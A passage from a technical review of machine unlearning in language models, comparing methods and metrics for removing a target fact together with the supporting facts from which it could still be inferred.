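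These findings suggest that the 2024 results were optimistic. Wu and colleagues had taught their models one fact per question, and that separation helps unlearning. Encyclopedias and news articles usually put several facts about a person in one paragraph, often in one sentence. A model that learned about Camila from a biography might lose even more of her other details when an operator tries to remove the fact about her child. But Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri studied only fine-tuned models, and leave open whether the same effects occur in pretraining, where a fact may appear in thousands of texts of every kind.

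Their scores also measure how much of the forget set the model still knows, whereas deep unlearning requires that the model's remaining facts not imply the forgotten ones. Spillover within a paragraph could even help deep unlearning by destroying supporting facts, but it would be just as likely to destroy the person's job or birthplace. Choosing the supporting facts deliberately and applying the unlearning training to them too, as Wang and colleagues do, still leaves paragraphs that mix facts to forget with facts to keep. The set {k, M, A} might take one fact from Camila's biography and two from Wyatt's, and the model should keep the rest of both. This resembles the case in which unlearning was almost entirely unselective.

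Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri recommend that developers prepare for later unlearning requests when they fine-tune a model, by paraphrasing the training data and keeping facts that somebody may want removed apart from the rest. Leaving sensitive facts out of the data would not always work, they argue, because requests often arrive after deployment and are hard to predict. For example, some celebrities may want a model to forget what Wikipedia says about their families, while others may prefer it to remember.

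The best way to lay out facts in the training text is less obvious for deep unlearning. A developer might write a person's family relationships in one passage and their career in another, so that an operator could later remove the whole family passage with less damage to the career facts. But this would also remove family facts that a minimal deletion set would keep. Giving every fact its own sentence would let the operator choose among deletion sets, but the training text would read like a list.

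## Unlearning the whole deletion set

Spillover from unlearning a single target rarely removes enough supporting facts, so an operator can add those facts to the forget set. Wang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with DUMIC, their path-based method, on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. They compared DUMIC with training on the targets alone and with training on every supporting fact their search found.

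### Three forget sets

For each model, Wang and colleagues took the 100 well-connected Harry Potter targets from their search test and built three forget sets:

- Targets only, with 100 facts.
- Targets and cut, which adds the facts in each target's minimum cut and has 236 facts for Qwen and 232 for Gemma.
- Targets and all supporting facts, with 616 facts for Qwen and 639 for Gemma.

They trained each model on each set with five methods: gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, GA_GDR and NPO_GDR. The retain sets for GA_GDR and NPO_GDR had as many facts as the forget sets. They unlearned all 100 targets together, whereas Wu and colleagues unlearned one at a time. They turned each target into a sentence using one of 19 templates.

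Training lasted up to five epochs, or passes through the forget set. Wang and colleagues kept the model from the last epoch at which it still answered more than 80% of 100 separate questions correctly, or from the epoch with the highest accuracy if none did. With four GPUs and four examples on each, five epochs take about 35 updates for 100 facts, 75 for 236 and 195 for 616. A larger forget set can therefore do better simply because the model trained for longer.

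### Scoring the supporting paths

The main measure is the Unlearning Effectiveness Score (UES). Let C_pre(P) be the model's confidence in the weakest fact of a supporting path P before unlearning, and C_unl(P) its confidence in the weakest fact afterwards. The path's score is

- 1, if the unlearned model answers a question about any of the path's facts wrongly or with "Unknown", or has zero confidence in one of them;
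- (C_pre(P) − C_unl(P)) / C_pre(P) otherwise.

UES averages the path scores for each target, then averages the results over all targets. Suppose a model infers that Ron and Ginny are siblings from two facts about their father, held with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. If training lowers the 0.8 to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the path scores (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25. If the model gets the question about either fact wrong, the path scores 1. The paths come from the reference graph, so those that DUMIC's search missed also count.

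The target is not part of any path, and the published results don't include a separate measure of direct recall, so a model could have a high UES and still state the target when asked. UES is also an average over paths, so it can be high when some paths remain intact. Targets on Qwen had a mean of 32 paths in the reference graph. If training breaks 30 of 32 paths and leaves two intact, the target scores 0.94, but anyone who finds either remaining path can still infer it.

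Local consistency (Loc) measures the damage to nearby facts. For each target, Wang and colleagues followed Wei and colleagues in sampling 30 facts within three steps of its subject or object, excluding the target and its supporting facts. Loc is the share of questions about these facts that the model answers the same way after unlearning as before, whether or not the answer is right.

The sample for one target can include facts that the operator deliberately deleted for another target, because the definition excludes only the first target's supporting facts. This could happen often, since the best-connected facts in the novels probably cluster around a few families. Part of a drop in Loc may therefore come from intended deletions, especially with more than 600 facts in the forget set.

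### What the larger sets achieve

In this table, each cell gives UES followed by Loc. The original models have a UES of 0 and a Loc of 1.

| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and cut | Targets and all supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.926 / 0.745 | 0.963 / 0.707 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.794 / 0.889 | 0.926 / 0.777 | 0.965 / 0.647 |
| Qwen, SimNPO | 0.806 / 0.854 | 0.905 / 0.780 | 0.946 / 0.652 |
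| Qwen, GA_GDR | 0.839 / 0.873 | 0.936 / 0.781 | 0.937 / 0.742 |
| Qwen, NPO_GDR | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.947 / 0.613 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 0.690 / 0.905 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.568 / 0.897 | 0.700 / 0.900 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.419 / 0.898 | 0.687 / 0.905 | 0.809 / 0.790 |
| Gemma, GA_GDR | 0.107 / 0.976 | 0.491 / 0.948 | 0.208 / 0.940 |
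| Gemma, NPO_GDR | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.583 / 0.844 | 0.999 / 0.196 |

With NPO_GDR on Gemma, adding the cut raises UES from 0.387 to 0.583 but removes some local knowledge. Adding all supporting facts raises UES to 0.999 but lowers Loc to 0.196, about the score expected from random guessing among five options.

On Qwen, training on the targets alone already gives a UES of about 0.8 with four of the five methods. General damage can't explain a score this high. With gradient ascent, the model changed its answers to 11.5% of the questions about nearby facts. If it had lost supporting facts independently at that rate, only 22% of two-fact paths and 31% of three-fact paths would have broken. The training must have damaged supporting facts much more than the nearby facts.

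A likely reason is that the targets support each other. If the forget set says that Ron is Ginny's brother and Fred is Ron's brother, training on it also removes a way to derive that Fred is Ginny's brother. A "targets only" forget set with 100 well-connected targets may therefore include many supporting facts. An operator who gets a single request would not have this advantage.

The best evidence for the cut comes from gradient ascent and NPO on Gemma. Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint from the second epoch for the targets-only set and from the first epoch for the set with the cut, after about 14 and 15 updates respectively. With almost the same amount of training, the cut raised UES by 0.138 for gradient ascent and 0.132 for NPO, and Loc rose slightly too. Scores on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell slightly, from 0.740 to 0.698 with gradient ascent and from 0.746 to 0.712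 with NPO, compared with 0.814 for the original model.

Even with the cut, no method reached a UES above 0.7 on Gemma. The search missed at least half of the reference paths on this model, and the cut covers only the paths it found. The training may also have failed to remove some of the facts in the cut, particularly where it stopped after one epoch. UES combines these two failures, so an operator can't tell from the score alone whether to search longer or train harder.

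### Perfect scores from broken models

Gradient ascent and NPO both reached a perfect UES on Gemma when the forget set contained all supporting facts, but both also reduced Loc and the reasoning score to zero. This happened within the first epoch, which Wang and colleagues kept because no later epoch did better on the separate questions.

A Loc of exactly zero is strange because the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D, so even a model that always answered "A" would agree with many of its earlier answers. Zero suggests that the model stopped producing a usable letter or chose "Unknown" every time, and in either case every path counts as broken.

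The model trained with gradient ascent may still have the knowledge but be unable to write it down. It scored 0.738 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 0.760 before unlearning. MMLU ranks the possible answers by the probability the model assigns to them, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The reasoning test requires it to write out its steps and give the exact answer, so it could fail that test without having forgotten who Ron's father is.

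GA_GDR on Gemma had the opposite problem, with a UES of only 0.208 when the forget set included all supporting facts, well below the 0.491 it reached with the cut. Its reasoning score also fell to 0.106. Adding supporting facts therefore doesn't always improve forgetting, even by this measure. Qwen's scores changed much less. With every method and forget set, its general knowledge score stayed within about 0.01 of the original and its reasoning score within 0.03.

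### The effect of choosing supporting facts

To separate the effect of the choice of facts from the effect of the amount of training, Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, the same size as the set with the cut, and trained on both for five epochs.

| Method | Targets only: UES / Loc | Targets and cut: UES / Loc | Change in UES | Change in Loc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
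| Gradient ascent | 0.871 / 0.857 | 0.926 / 0.745 | +0.055 | −0.112 |
| NPO | 0.893 / 0.870 | 0.926 / 0.777 | +0.033 | −0.093 |
| SimNPO | 0.869 / 0.817 | 0.905 / 0.780 | +0.036 | −0.037 |
| GA_GDR | 0.871 / 0.863 | 0.936 / 0.781 | +0.065 | −0.082 |
| NPO_GDR | 0.716 / 0.924 | 0.883 / 0.891 | +0.167 | −0.033 |

Adding the cut to the original 100 targets raised UES on Qwen by 0.157 on average. Just enlarging the targets-only set produces 0.085 of that gain, a little more than half. Choosing supporting facts adds the other 0.071, but Loc falls with all five methods, and with four of them it falls by more than UES rises.

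The gain looks better when measured by what remains intact. Without the cut, the average UES in this comparison is 0.844, which is 0.156 short of a perfect score. With the cut, the gap is 0.085, so choosing supporting facts nearly halves it. The remaining gap may be the more useful figure for an operator who wants no path to survive.

But each setting gives only one combination of UES and Loc, and an operator could also train harder on the targets alone and accept more damage. If the operator requires a Loc of at least 0.85, the best run with the cut is NPO_GDR, with a UES of 0.883, while NPO on the enlarged targets-only set reaches 0.893. If the requirement is 0.88, NPO_GDR with the cut is clearly ahead, because the best targets-only run that qualifies has a UES of 0.799. A full curve of UES against Loc for each forget set would allow a better comparison than these single points. Adding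 136 randomly chosen facts from the same neighbourhood instead of the cut would show how much of the gain depends on the algorithm that picks the facts.

### Epochs, low-rank adaptation and the number of targets

On Qwen, most of the improvement in UES came in the first two or three epochs. SimNPO with the cut went from about 0.68 after one epoch to 0.88 after two. Local damage kept growing, and with gradient ascent Loc fell from about 0.92 to 0.74 over the five epochs. The selection rule takes the latest epoch with acceptable accuracy, which on Qwen was the fifth for every method and forget set. Stopping after two or three epochs would probably have kept more of the nearby facts with only slightly less forgetting. Luck can also decide whether a model near the accuracy limit passes, because the standard error is 0.04 with 100 questions and a true accuracy of 0.8.

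These runs changed all of the model's parameters, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it freezes the original parameters and, for selected weight matrices, trains two much smaller matrices whose product it adds to the frozen one. Wang and colleagues also tried LoRA on Qwen, and forgetting became much weaker. With the targets alone, UES was 0.109 for gradient ascent, −0.168 for NPO and −0.643 for GA_GDR. With the cut, gradient ascent reached a UES of 0.789, but Loc fell to 0.730 and reasoning fell from 0.900 to 0.622. The UES for NPO_GDR stayed slightly negative even with the cut, at −0.051.

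UES turns negative when the model becomes more confident in the weakest facts of the paths. A path that starts at 0.5 and rises to certainty scores −1, so an average of −0.643 implies that confidence rose sharply on a large share of the paths. The measured rise may reflect overconfidence rather than better knowledge of these facts, because unlearning can make a model overconfident and the calibration came from the original model.

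The LoRA results may also partly reflect the learning rate. LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full training, and Wang and colleagues only doubled it. An operator with limited memory should try higher rates before ruling out LoRA.

The number of targets also made a large difference. With the cut and full training on Qwen, average UES across the five methods was 0.99 for the 50 targets with the most supporting paths, 0.92 for the top 100 and 0.73 for the top 200. Gradient ascent had the highest UES for 200 targets, at 0.84, while SimNPO fell to 0.49.

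Wang and colleagues suspect that search coverage is lower for less connected targets, which may explain part of this decline. If the first 100 targets kept their score of 0.92 when the forget set grew, the second 100 must have averaged only about 0.54. For SimNPO, on the same assumption, they would have averaged about 0.07, which would mean the training barely affected them. Unlearning 200 targets at once may also have weakened the result for all of them. Training on the second 100 alone would distinguish the two explanations.

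If poor coverage is the reason, ordinary requests may be harder than this benchmark, because most facts people want removed will not be among the best-connected facts in a long series of novels.

### Spreading the forgetting without a list

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared similar forget sets in an earlier, smaller experiment, reported in *UIPE*. They had GPT-4 invent 12 people with ten private details each and write a target fact and one related fact for every detail. The related fact suggests the target, as a patient's regular insulin injections suggest a diagnosis of diabetes. They taught both kinds of fact to LLaMA-2-7b-chat and then applied gradient ascent for up to ten epochs.

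Unlearning the related facts along with the targets removed the targets more thoroughly than unlearning the targets alone, and general performance was similar. A model that had never learned the related facts also forgot the targets better than one that had. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rebuild a forgotten fact from related ones.

Unlike UES, this test measured whether the model still gave the target when asked, so it fills a gap in the DUMIC results. But it has the same weakness as the main DUMIC comparison, because the combined forget set was twice as large. Each target also had only one related fact, so the experiment didn't involve choosing among deletion sets.

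Wang, Zhang and colleagues considered it infeasible to list all related facts for a real model, so their method, UIPE, tries to remove them through the model's parameters instead. A fact's gradient is the direction in parameter space that changes the model's probability for that fact fastest. If two facts have similar gradients, training the model to forget one also partly trains it to forget the other. If v is the parameter change that removes the target fact and R is the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and a related fact's gradient, the part of v that acts on the related fact has length |v| × R. This effect on related facts stops growing once the target is gone, because the target's gradient then no longer points to where the model stored it.

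UIPE gets around this by extending the finished change in a straight line:

new parameters = original + (1 + α)v.

With α = 0.5, for example, the push on every fact grows by half. A fact whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the target's gets four times the push of one with a similarity of 0.2. The operator doesn't need a list, but the method also affects facts that have similar gradients and don't support the target.

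On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, UIPE worked best when the forget set was 1% of the data. At 10%, it improved forgetting only slightly for three of the four methods it was added to, and not for the fourth. The operator has to find α by trial and error, and with gradient ascent, setting it too high made forgetting worse again.

PERMU, introduced in *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), also works without a list of supporting facts. The paper includes rephrased facts, reversed relations and one-step inferences in what the model should forget. PERMU uses perturbed versions of the target examples to find the words tied to a fact, then lowers the probability of all of them together. The best reported improvements are 50.40% on the targets and 40.73% on the related knowledge, with models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. However, one-step inferences are much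 easier to cover than the longer paths that DUMIC looks for.

All of this depends on forgetting spreading to the right facts, and the evidence for that is mixed. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used personal details from about 500,000 emails of the energy company Enron to test what predicts whether unlearning some people's details also removes other people's. Gradient similarity predicted it well, with a correlation of 0.73, but links between senders and recipients didn't (−0.04). These links aren't derivations, since two people having exchanged emails doesn't imply either one's address. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that forgetting will spread from one person to another because they are connected in a graph.

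Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, found no extra spillover even between facts about the same person. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors, then used gradient ascent to unlearn five facts per author. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from almost 1 to 0.31 for the unlearned facts. It was 0.62 for the other facts about the same authors, close to the 0.66 for facts about different authors.

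Wang, Zhang and colleagues did find that related facts weakened, but those facts implied the targets, while different details about a TOFU author mostly don't imply each other. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they also didn't compare the weakening with general decay. An operator who knows which facts support the target should therefore put them in the forget set rather than rely on spillover to remove them.

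The list should contain only facts that the model knows. When Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the requested facts ended at almost the same probability as without the additions, 0.29, but the probability for facts about other authors fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. Running the deletion algorithms as if the model knew everything in the closure, as a precaution, can therefore damage its other knowledge. DUMIC avoids much of this damage by checking that the model knows a supporting fact before adding it.

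### Forgetting everything about a person

Other 2026 methods build the forget set by prompting the model for facts about a person. Unlike DUMIC, none of those discussed here selects facts by derivation. CONFS, by Kim and colleagues, breaks the model's answers into triples and prompts it for further details. It keeps the statements that the model repeats consistently and turns them into training questions.

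*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from only a person's name or a short description of them. Its method, MAGE, queries the model repeatedly, keeps the names that come up often, and continues from those names to build a graph of what the model associates with the person. It then writes questions whose answer is the person, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and questions about neighbouring people that the model should still be able to answer. *GONE* (2026) goes further, with a method that suppresses the target while protecting the neighbouring facts.

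Removing everything about Camila would delete the target, her marriage and any other fact stored under her name, including her job and birthplace, which a minimal deletion set would keep. The removed facts still might not form a deletion set, because a derivation can avoid her name until its last step or use facts stored only under Wyatt's. The removal can also damage the model's knowledge of other people. With NPO, MAGE lowered the model's score on questions about the targets from 0.68 to 0.33, but the score on neighbouring questions also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40. Such methods are better suited to a person who wants everything about them removed than to one who objects to a single fact.

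### Writing the training examples

The wording of the chosen facts also affects the result. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, wrote training questions about 25 facts on each of four topics, including the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. They asked for each fact directly and in reverse, with many paraphrases, and included a wide range of facts to keep. After NPO with an older training set, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still revealed 92% of the Challenger facts in answer to reverse questions, compared with none after NPO with the new questions.

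The paper's own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse politely instead of merely making the right answer unlikely. The trained model revealed no Challenger fact in response to any kind of question, even indirect ones it hadn't seen in training, and kept almost all of the other knowledge tested.

The indirect questions mostly don't test whether a model can derive the target from its supporting facts. One asks how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. The model has to work out which disaster this is, but it then needs the target fact itself, since nothing else in the question implies the number of seconds. Whether training on varied questions about a target also stops a model from deriving it from supporting facts remains open, so those facts may still be needed in the deletion set. An operator could combine the two approaches. To unlearn that Wyatt's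 father is Xavier, the operator would train on questions about who Wyatt's father is and who Xavier's child is, each worded in several ways.

For models that reason before they answer, the forget set can include the reasoning. *R-TOFU* (2025) reports that training such models to forget only the final answer left traces of the information in their reasoning. When the forget set was 1% of the data, training on the reasoning steps alone worked best, even for removing the final answers. An operator could write out each derivation as a chain of steps and add it to the forget set. This might stop the model from drawing the conclusion, but it would not stop an outsider from asking the model for the separate facts and combining them.

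## Testing whether the fact can still be inferred

After training, an operator has to check whether anyone can still infer the target. In some tests, a separate judge decides whether the target follows from the facts the model still states. In others, the model has to do the reasoning itself to answer indirect questions. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### A judge in the outsider's place

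Real facts rarely come with a list of rules for computing a closure, so Wei and colleagues use o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as a judge. After unlearning, they run their search on the model again and give o4-mini the facts the search finds. With each fact they include the entropy of the unlearned model's answer, and they explain in the instructions which values mean "very confident" and which mean "not confident".

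The judge must treat the supplied facts as true and use no other knowledge. It first looks for a single fact that states the target or something very close to it, then for chains of facts that imply it, and finally gives a score from 0 to 5. In one worked example from its instructions, the target is that Einstein lived in the USA. The supplied facts are that he worked at Princeton University, the university is in New Jersey, and New Jersey is part of the USA. The score is 3 because the model's confidence in the first fact is limited and people usually, but not always, live where they work.

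Wei and colleagues chose 200 targets from the YAGO3-10 knowledge graph for each of two models, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested gradient ascent, NPO, NegGrad+, random labels and SCRUB. Random labels trains the model to continue the target texts with random tokens. SCRUB keeps the model's predictions close to the original's on a retain set and pushes them away from the original's on the forget set. They ran each method with full training and with LoRA, and wrote the targets either as sentences or as multiple-choice questions, for a total of 40 runs. The forget sets contained only the targets, so the results show how much the supporting facts reveal about the targets when those facts are not deleted.

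The score for a run, called UES, is the relative fall in the judge's rating, averaged over the targets, so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6. Wang and colleagues later used the same name for their score based on paths. Wei and colleagues computed their UES once with the judge seeing only the target and the model's confidence in it, and once with the judge seeing everything the search found. This table shows some of the runs, along with Loc, the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

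| Model, method and training | Target alone | With related facts | Loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, NPO, sentences, LoRA | 0.181 | 0.010 | 0.989 |
| LLaMA, NPO, questions, LoRA | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| LLaMA, NegGrad+, questions, full | 0.956 | 0.904 | 0.175 |
| LLaMA, SCRUB, questions, full | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.145 |
| Qwen, NPO, sentences, LoRA | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.943 |
| Qwen, NegGrad+, sentences, full | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.848 |

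Unlearning looked less effective in all 40 runs once the judge saw the related facts. Wei and colleagues stress that the score fell by at least 20% in most runs and by more than 30% in over half. Some of these percentages are large only because the unlearning had barely worked. With random labels and full training on LLaMA, for example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 is a 74% drop. In absolute terms, the average fall over all 40 runs is about 0.09.

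Among the runs that kept Loc at 0.8 or above, none scored higher than 0.585 with the related facts. As with average recall, an operator can't use this score to work out how many targets are safe. A target counts as inferable if it is rated 3 or higher, so a fall from 3 to 2 protects it. That fall contributes only 0.33 to the average, less than the 0.4 from a fall from 5 to 3, which leaves the target inferable. The share of targets rated below 3 would be more useful.

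### What the judge finds

Some leaks require almost no inference. One target fact was that the footballer Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C. Unlearning raised the entropy of the model's answer about this fact from 0.437 to 1.328 bits, above the 1-bit limit for a fact that the model still holds. But the model still confirmed that Morten worked at Wanderers F.C., which means almost the same thing for a footballer. An operator can catch such cases with little effort by adding near-synonyms of the target's relation to the forget set.

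Other leaks are real chains of inference. The model forgot that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto, but not that Oxford owns Brookfield Office Properties, which in turn owns Brookfield Place. In a third case, the model forgot that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey, but still held that the township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in that county. Neighbouring towns can be in different counties, so no strict rule would derive the target. A deletion set computed from strict rules could therefore leave both facts in place, and an outsider would still guess the target correctly from them.

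Facts in which the model is less confident also help the judge, so Wei and colleagues measured less leakage when they lowered the entropy limit. A limit of 0.5 bits, for example, admits only facts that the model gives a probability of at least 0.89.

Part of this difference may come from how the score compares the model before and after unlearning. For example, the judge used the fact that the firm B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties to infer that the firm created Brookfield Place. The entropy of the first fact rose from 0.134 to 0.512 bits during unlearning. With a limit of 0.5 bits, that fact would be in the judge's list before unlearning but not afterwards, although the model still gave it a probability of almost 0.9. A strict limit therefore counts weakened facts as removed. A lenient limit is better for an operator who wants to know what an outsider could infer.

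As in the DUMIC tests on Gemma, a high score can also come from a model that no longer answers in the required format. After NegGrad+ with full training on questions, LLaMA confirmed less than 1% of the original supporting facts, and the score was 0.904. But it had lost hardly any general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling only from 0.633 to 0.627. Wei and colleagues observed that models trained on such questions sometimes stopped giving any of the three permitted answers. A search that relies on the answer "Yes" then finds nothing to give the judge, although an outsider who asks an open question might still get the fact. It would be safer to search with questions in a form that the training didn't use.

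### How well the judge agrees with people

To check the judge, Wei and colleagues took 50 targets that a model still held and hid some of the related facts at random, so that the evidence varied from weak to strong. The judge scored each case three times, and three PhD students scored it once each under the same instructions. The judge's average scores correlated strongly with the students'. The researchers also read the judge's explanations for the 50 targets and found no case where it relied on outside knowledge.

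The judge and the human raters both made large mistakes, though. In one case, the list of 47 facts included the target itself. The judge gave it a 5, but people overlooked it among so many other facts and gave a 0. In another case, about Mooresville and Iredell County, people found a chain of three facts and gave a 4, while the judge missed the chain and gave a 1. The second kind of error is more dangerous because it lets an inferable target pass. Having several judges score the same list and keeping the highest score would reduce this risk but would cause more false alarms. Wei and colleagues also warn that a real adversary may reason better than their judge or their students.

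### Asking the model roundabout questions

The other kind of test uses only the model's answers. *GONE* introduces both a benchmark and an unlearning method, with facts taken from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. The operator trains the model only on direct questions about the targets. The test then adds paraphrases, inverse questions (which swap what is given and what is asked), and two-hop and three-hop questions (which require combining two or three facts). DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions, and the benchmark keeps those that the models could answer before unlearning.

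The method, Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping (NEDS), suppresses the target while training the model to keep ten neighbouring facts. It picks these from the part of the knowledge graph around the target, favouring those closest to it in meaning. To the NPO loss on the target question, it adds the term

λ Σₙ wₙ (−log π(yₙ|xₙ)).

This is the ordinary training loss on the neighbouring questions xₙ and answers yₙ, weighted by wₙ. λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping.

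The forgetting scores measure how little of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, so 1 means no overlap. Locality measures the overlap on questions about distant facts, where more is better. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Wikidata questions:

| | Direct | Paraphrased | Inverse | Multi-hop | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
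| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Prompt telling the model to refuse | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.950 | 0.273 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

NPO's forgetting weakened as the questions moved away from the training format, which is the usual pattern. NEDS had almost no such weakness except on inverse questions. On another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, NEDS had a smaller advantage. It scored 0.999 on multi-hop questions, compared with 0.998 for NPO, and NPO did better on inverse questions, scoring 0.730 compared with 0.562 for NEDS.

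### Does NEDS make deletion sets unnecessary?

Although NEDS trains the model to forget only the target, no multi-hop question in the test brought the answer back. But the test doesn't measure whether anyone can still infer the target, so this result doesn't show that an operator can skip the search for supporting facts.

A typical chain in *GONE* links a film to its director and the director to a country of citizenship. If the target is who directed the film, the two-hop question asks for the country of the film's director, and the model needs the target as a premise to answer it. Deep unlearning concerns inference in the opposite direction, from other facts to the target. In the invented family, the target is that Wyatt is Camila's child. Answering "Where was Camila's child born?" requires this fact, while the facts about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father imply it. A model that fails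 the birthplace question may still correctly answer who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is.

NEDS could even make things worse for the operator here, because it protects facts that are close to the target in the graph and in meaning, and supporting facts tend to be close in both ways. For Camila, the protected facts could include that Wyatt's father is Xavier, which a deletion set might remove.

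The refusal prompt changes no parameters, so the model retains all its knowledge, yet it scored 0.950 on the multi-hop test. A high multi-hop score is therefore weak evidence about what a model knows. NEDS doesn't work by refusing, since the model never gave a refusal in the test, but it could suppress answers in a less visible way. After NEDS, the correct answers still had an average probability of 0.786 on direct questions, down from 0.943, and 0.753 on multi-hop questions. These probabilities are hard to reconcile with answers that share no words with the correct ones.

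An additional experiment in *GONE* raises more doubt about the main result. To test how much the choice of neighbours matters, *GONE* replaced some of them with random entities and trained Llama-3-8B again. The comparison run, which kept all the original neighbours, scored 0.062 on direct questions and 0.223 on multi-hop questions, with a locality of 0.882. This run should have resembled the main result, but by these scores the model hardly forgot anything. Someone needs to reproduce the perfect scores before operators rely on them.

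Eval-DU would allow a fairer test. One could teach a model the facts about the invented families, remove a target fact with NEDS, ask about every other fact, and compute the closure of the correct answers. If the target was outside the closure, NEDS would have achieved deep unlearning without a deletion set. Otherwise, the model would only have stopped giving the target as an answer, and the fact could still be inferred from its other answers.

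### Why longer questions can recover more

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, remove everything about a person instead of a single fact. Before unlearning, their program queries the model about the person, turns the answers into triples, and repeats this for the entities it finds to build a graph. With typical settings, the graph for one person has about 58 entities at the first level and 141 by the third, and building it takes between 228 and 1,942 calls to the model. Because the graph comes from the model's own answers, the test covers what this model could answer before unlearning, and researchers can use one graph to test many unlearning methods.

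Paths in the graph become questions of different lengths. If the model is to forget Stephen King, a one-hop question asks who wrote *The Shining*, and a two-hop question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. Shah and colleagues tested 12 methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with famous people as targets. On average, the unlearned models still answered 20.1% of one-hop questions, 27.0% of two-hop questions and 33.9% of three-hop questions correctly. The original model's accuracy fell with question length, from 98.6% to 97.2% to 84.1%, so the rise is steeper relative to the original model. The unlearned models kept about a fifth of its accuracy on one-hop questions and two-fifths on three-hop questions.

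Using a different name for the entity in the middle of a two-hop question raised accuracy by a further 2.4 points. Prompting the model to solve the question step by step made almost no difference.

To find out why, Shah and colleagues decoded what the model represents at each layer. For a one-hop question, the author mostly appears in the middle layers. For a two-hop question, *The Shining* appears in layers 1 to 11 and Stephen King only in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning disrupts the layers where the model usually retrieves the author but leaves the later retrieval intact. The explanation is plausible, but they compared where the answers appear and did not show that blocking the later layers would stop the model from recovering the author.

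A simpler possible explanation is that the model associates Jack Torrance directly with Stephen King, because many texts mention the two together, and never uses the fact about who wrote *The Shining*. If the model looks up that fact in a later layer, deleting supporting facts won't help, and the operator has to train on more varied questions about the target. If it uses the direct association, that association belongs in the deletion set.

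### Six forms of reasoning

Chains are only one way to reach a conclusion. Qian and colleagues built questions for six forms of reasoning from facts in MQuAKE and in the Harry Potter books. They score forgetting as the percentage of the model's original accuracy that is lost after unlearning, so 0 means no forgetting and 100 means complete forgetting. The table gives their scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with examples from the invented family.

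| Form of question | Illustration | Task vector | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is Camila's child? | 59.0 | 71.9 | 72.0 |
| Chain | Where was Camila's child born? | 63.5 | 60.6 | 82.8 |
| Rule and case (modus ponens) | All Camila's children inherit land. What does Wyatt inherit? | 52.7 | 63.0 | 76.7 |
| Same person, other name | Who is Mrs Ross's child? | 39.8 | 59.9 | 69.1 |
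| Shared property | What do Wyatt and his sister have in common? | 69.4 | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Elimination | Wyatt's mother is Camila or Dora, and she isn't Dora. Who is she? | 34.9 | 31.4 | 33.3 |
| Modus tollens | All Camila's children inherit land. Omar inherits none. What follows? | 27.6 | 26.8 | 88.6 |

The task vector method appears to remove about 60% of the knowledge when tested only with direct questions and chains, but it scores about half that on elimination and modus tollens. The hardest form depends on the method. Elimination was one of the two most resistant forms for gradient ascent in this table, but a method that acts on the model's attention scored 71.0 on elimination and −43.9 on modus tollens, meaning that the model answered more modus tollens questions correctly after unlearning than before.

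Some of this resistance may come from the questions. One of the Harry Potter examples says that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person won't learn it, then asks what follows. The question alone is enough to conclude that this person isn't Dumbledore's student. A model that has forgotten everything about Dumbledore should still get it right, and failing would be a sign of damaged reasoning. The same goes for elimination when the question lists all the candidates and rules out all but one. An operator could measure this effect by replacing the names with invented ones that the model has never seen, since any question it still answers correctly needs no stored knowledge.

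Qian and colleagues also found that simple recovery attacks, which add no new information, can bring back much of what a model seems to have forgotten.

### Why elimination escapes a deletion set built from chains

Elimination and modus tollens also matter when the premises are in the model instead of the question, because a search for chains can miss such inferences. Suppose the model holds that Wyatt's mother sits on the school board, that Camila, Dora and Eve are the only women on it, and that Dora and Eve have no children. These facts imply that Camila is Wyatt's mother, which restates the target. The first two link Camila to Wyatt through the board, but this chain leaves three candidates, so the model that checks DUMIC's paths might reject it as too weak. The fact that Dora has no children isn't on any route between Camila and Wyatt, so the search never considers it.

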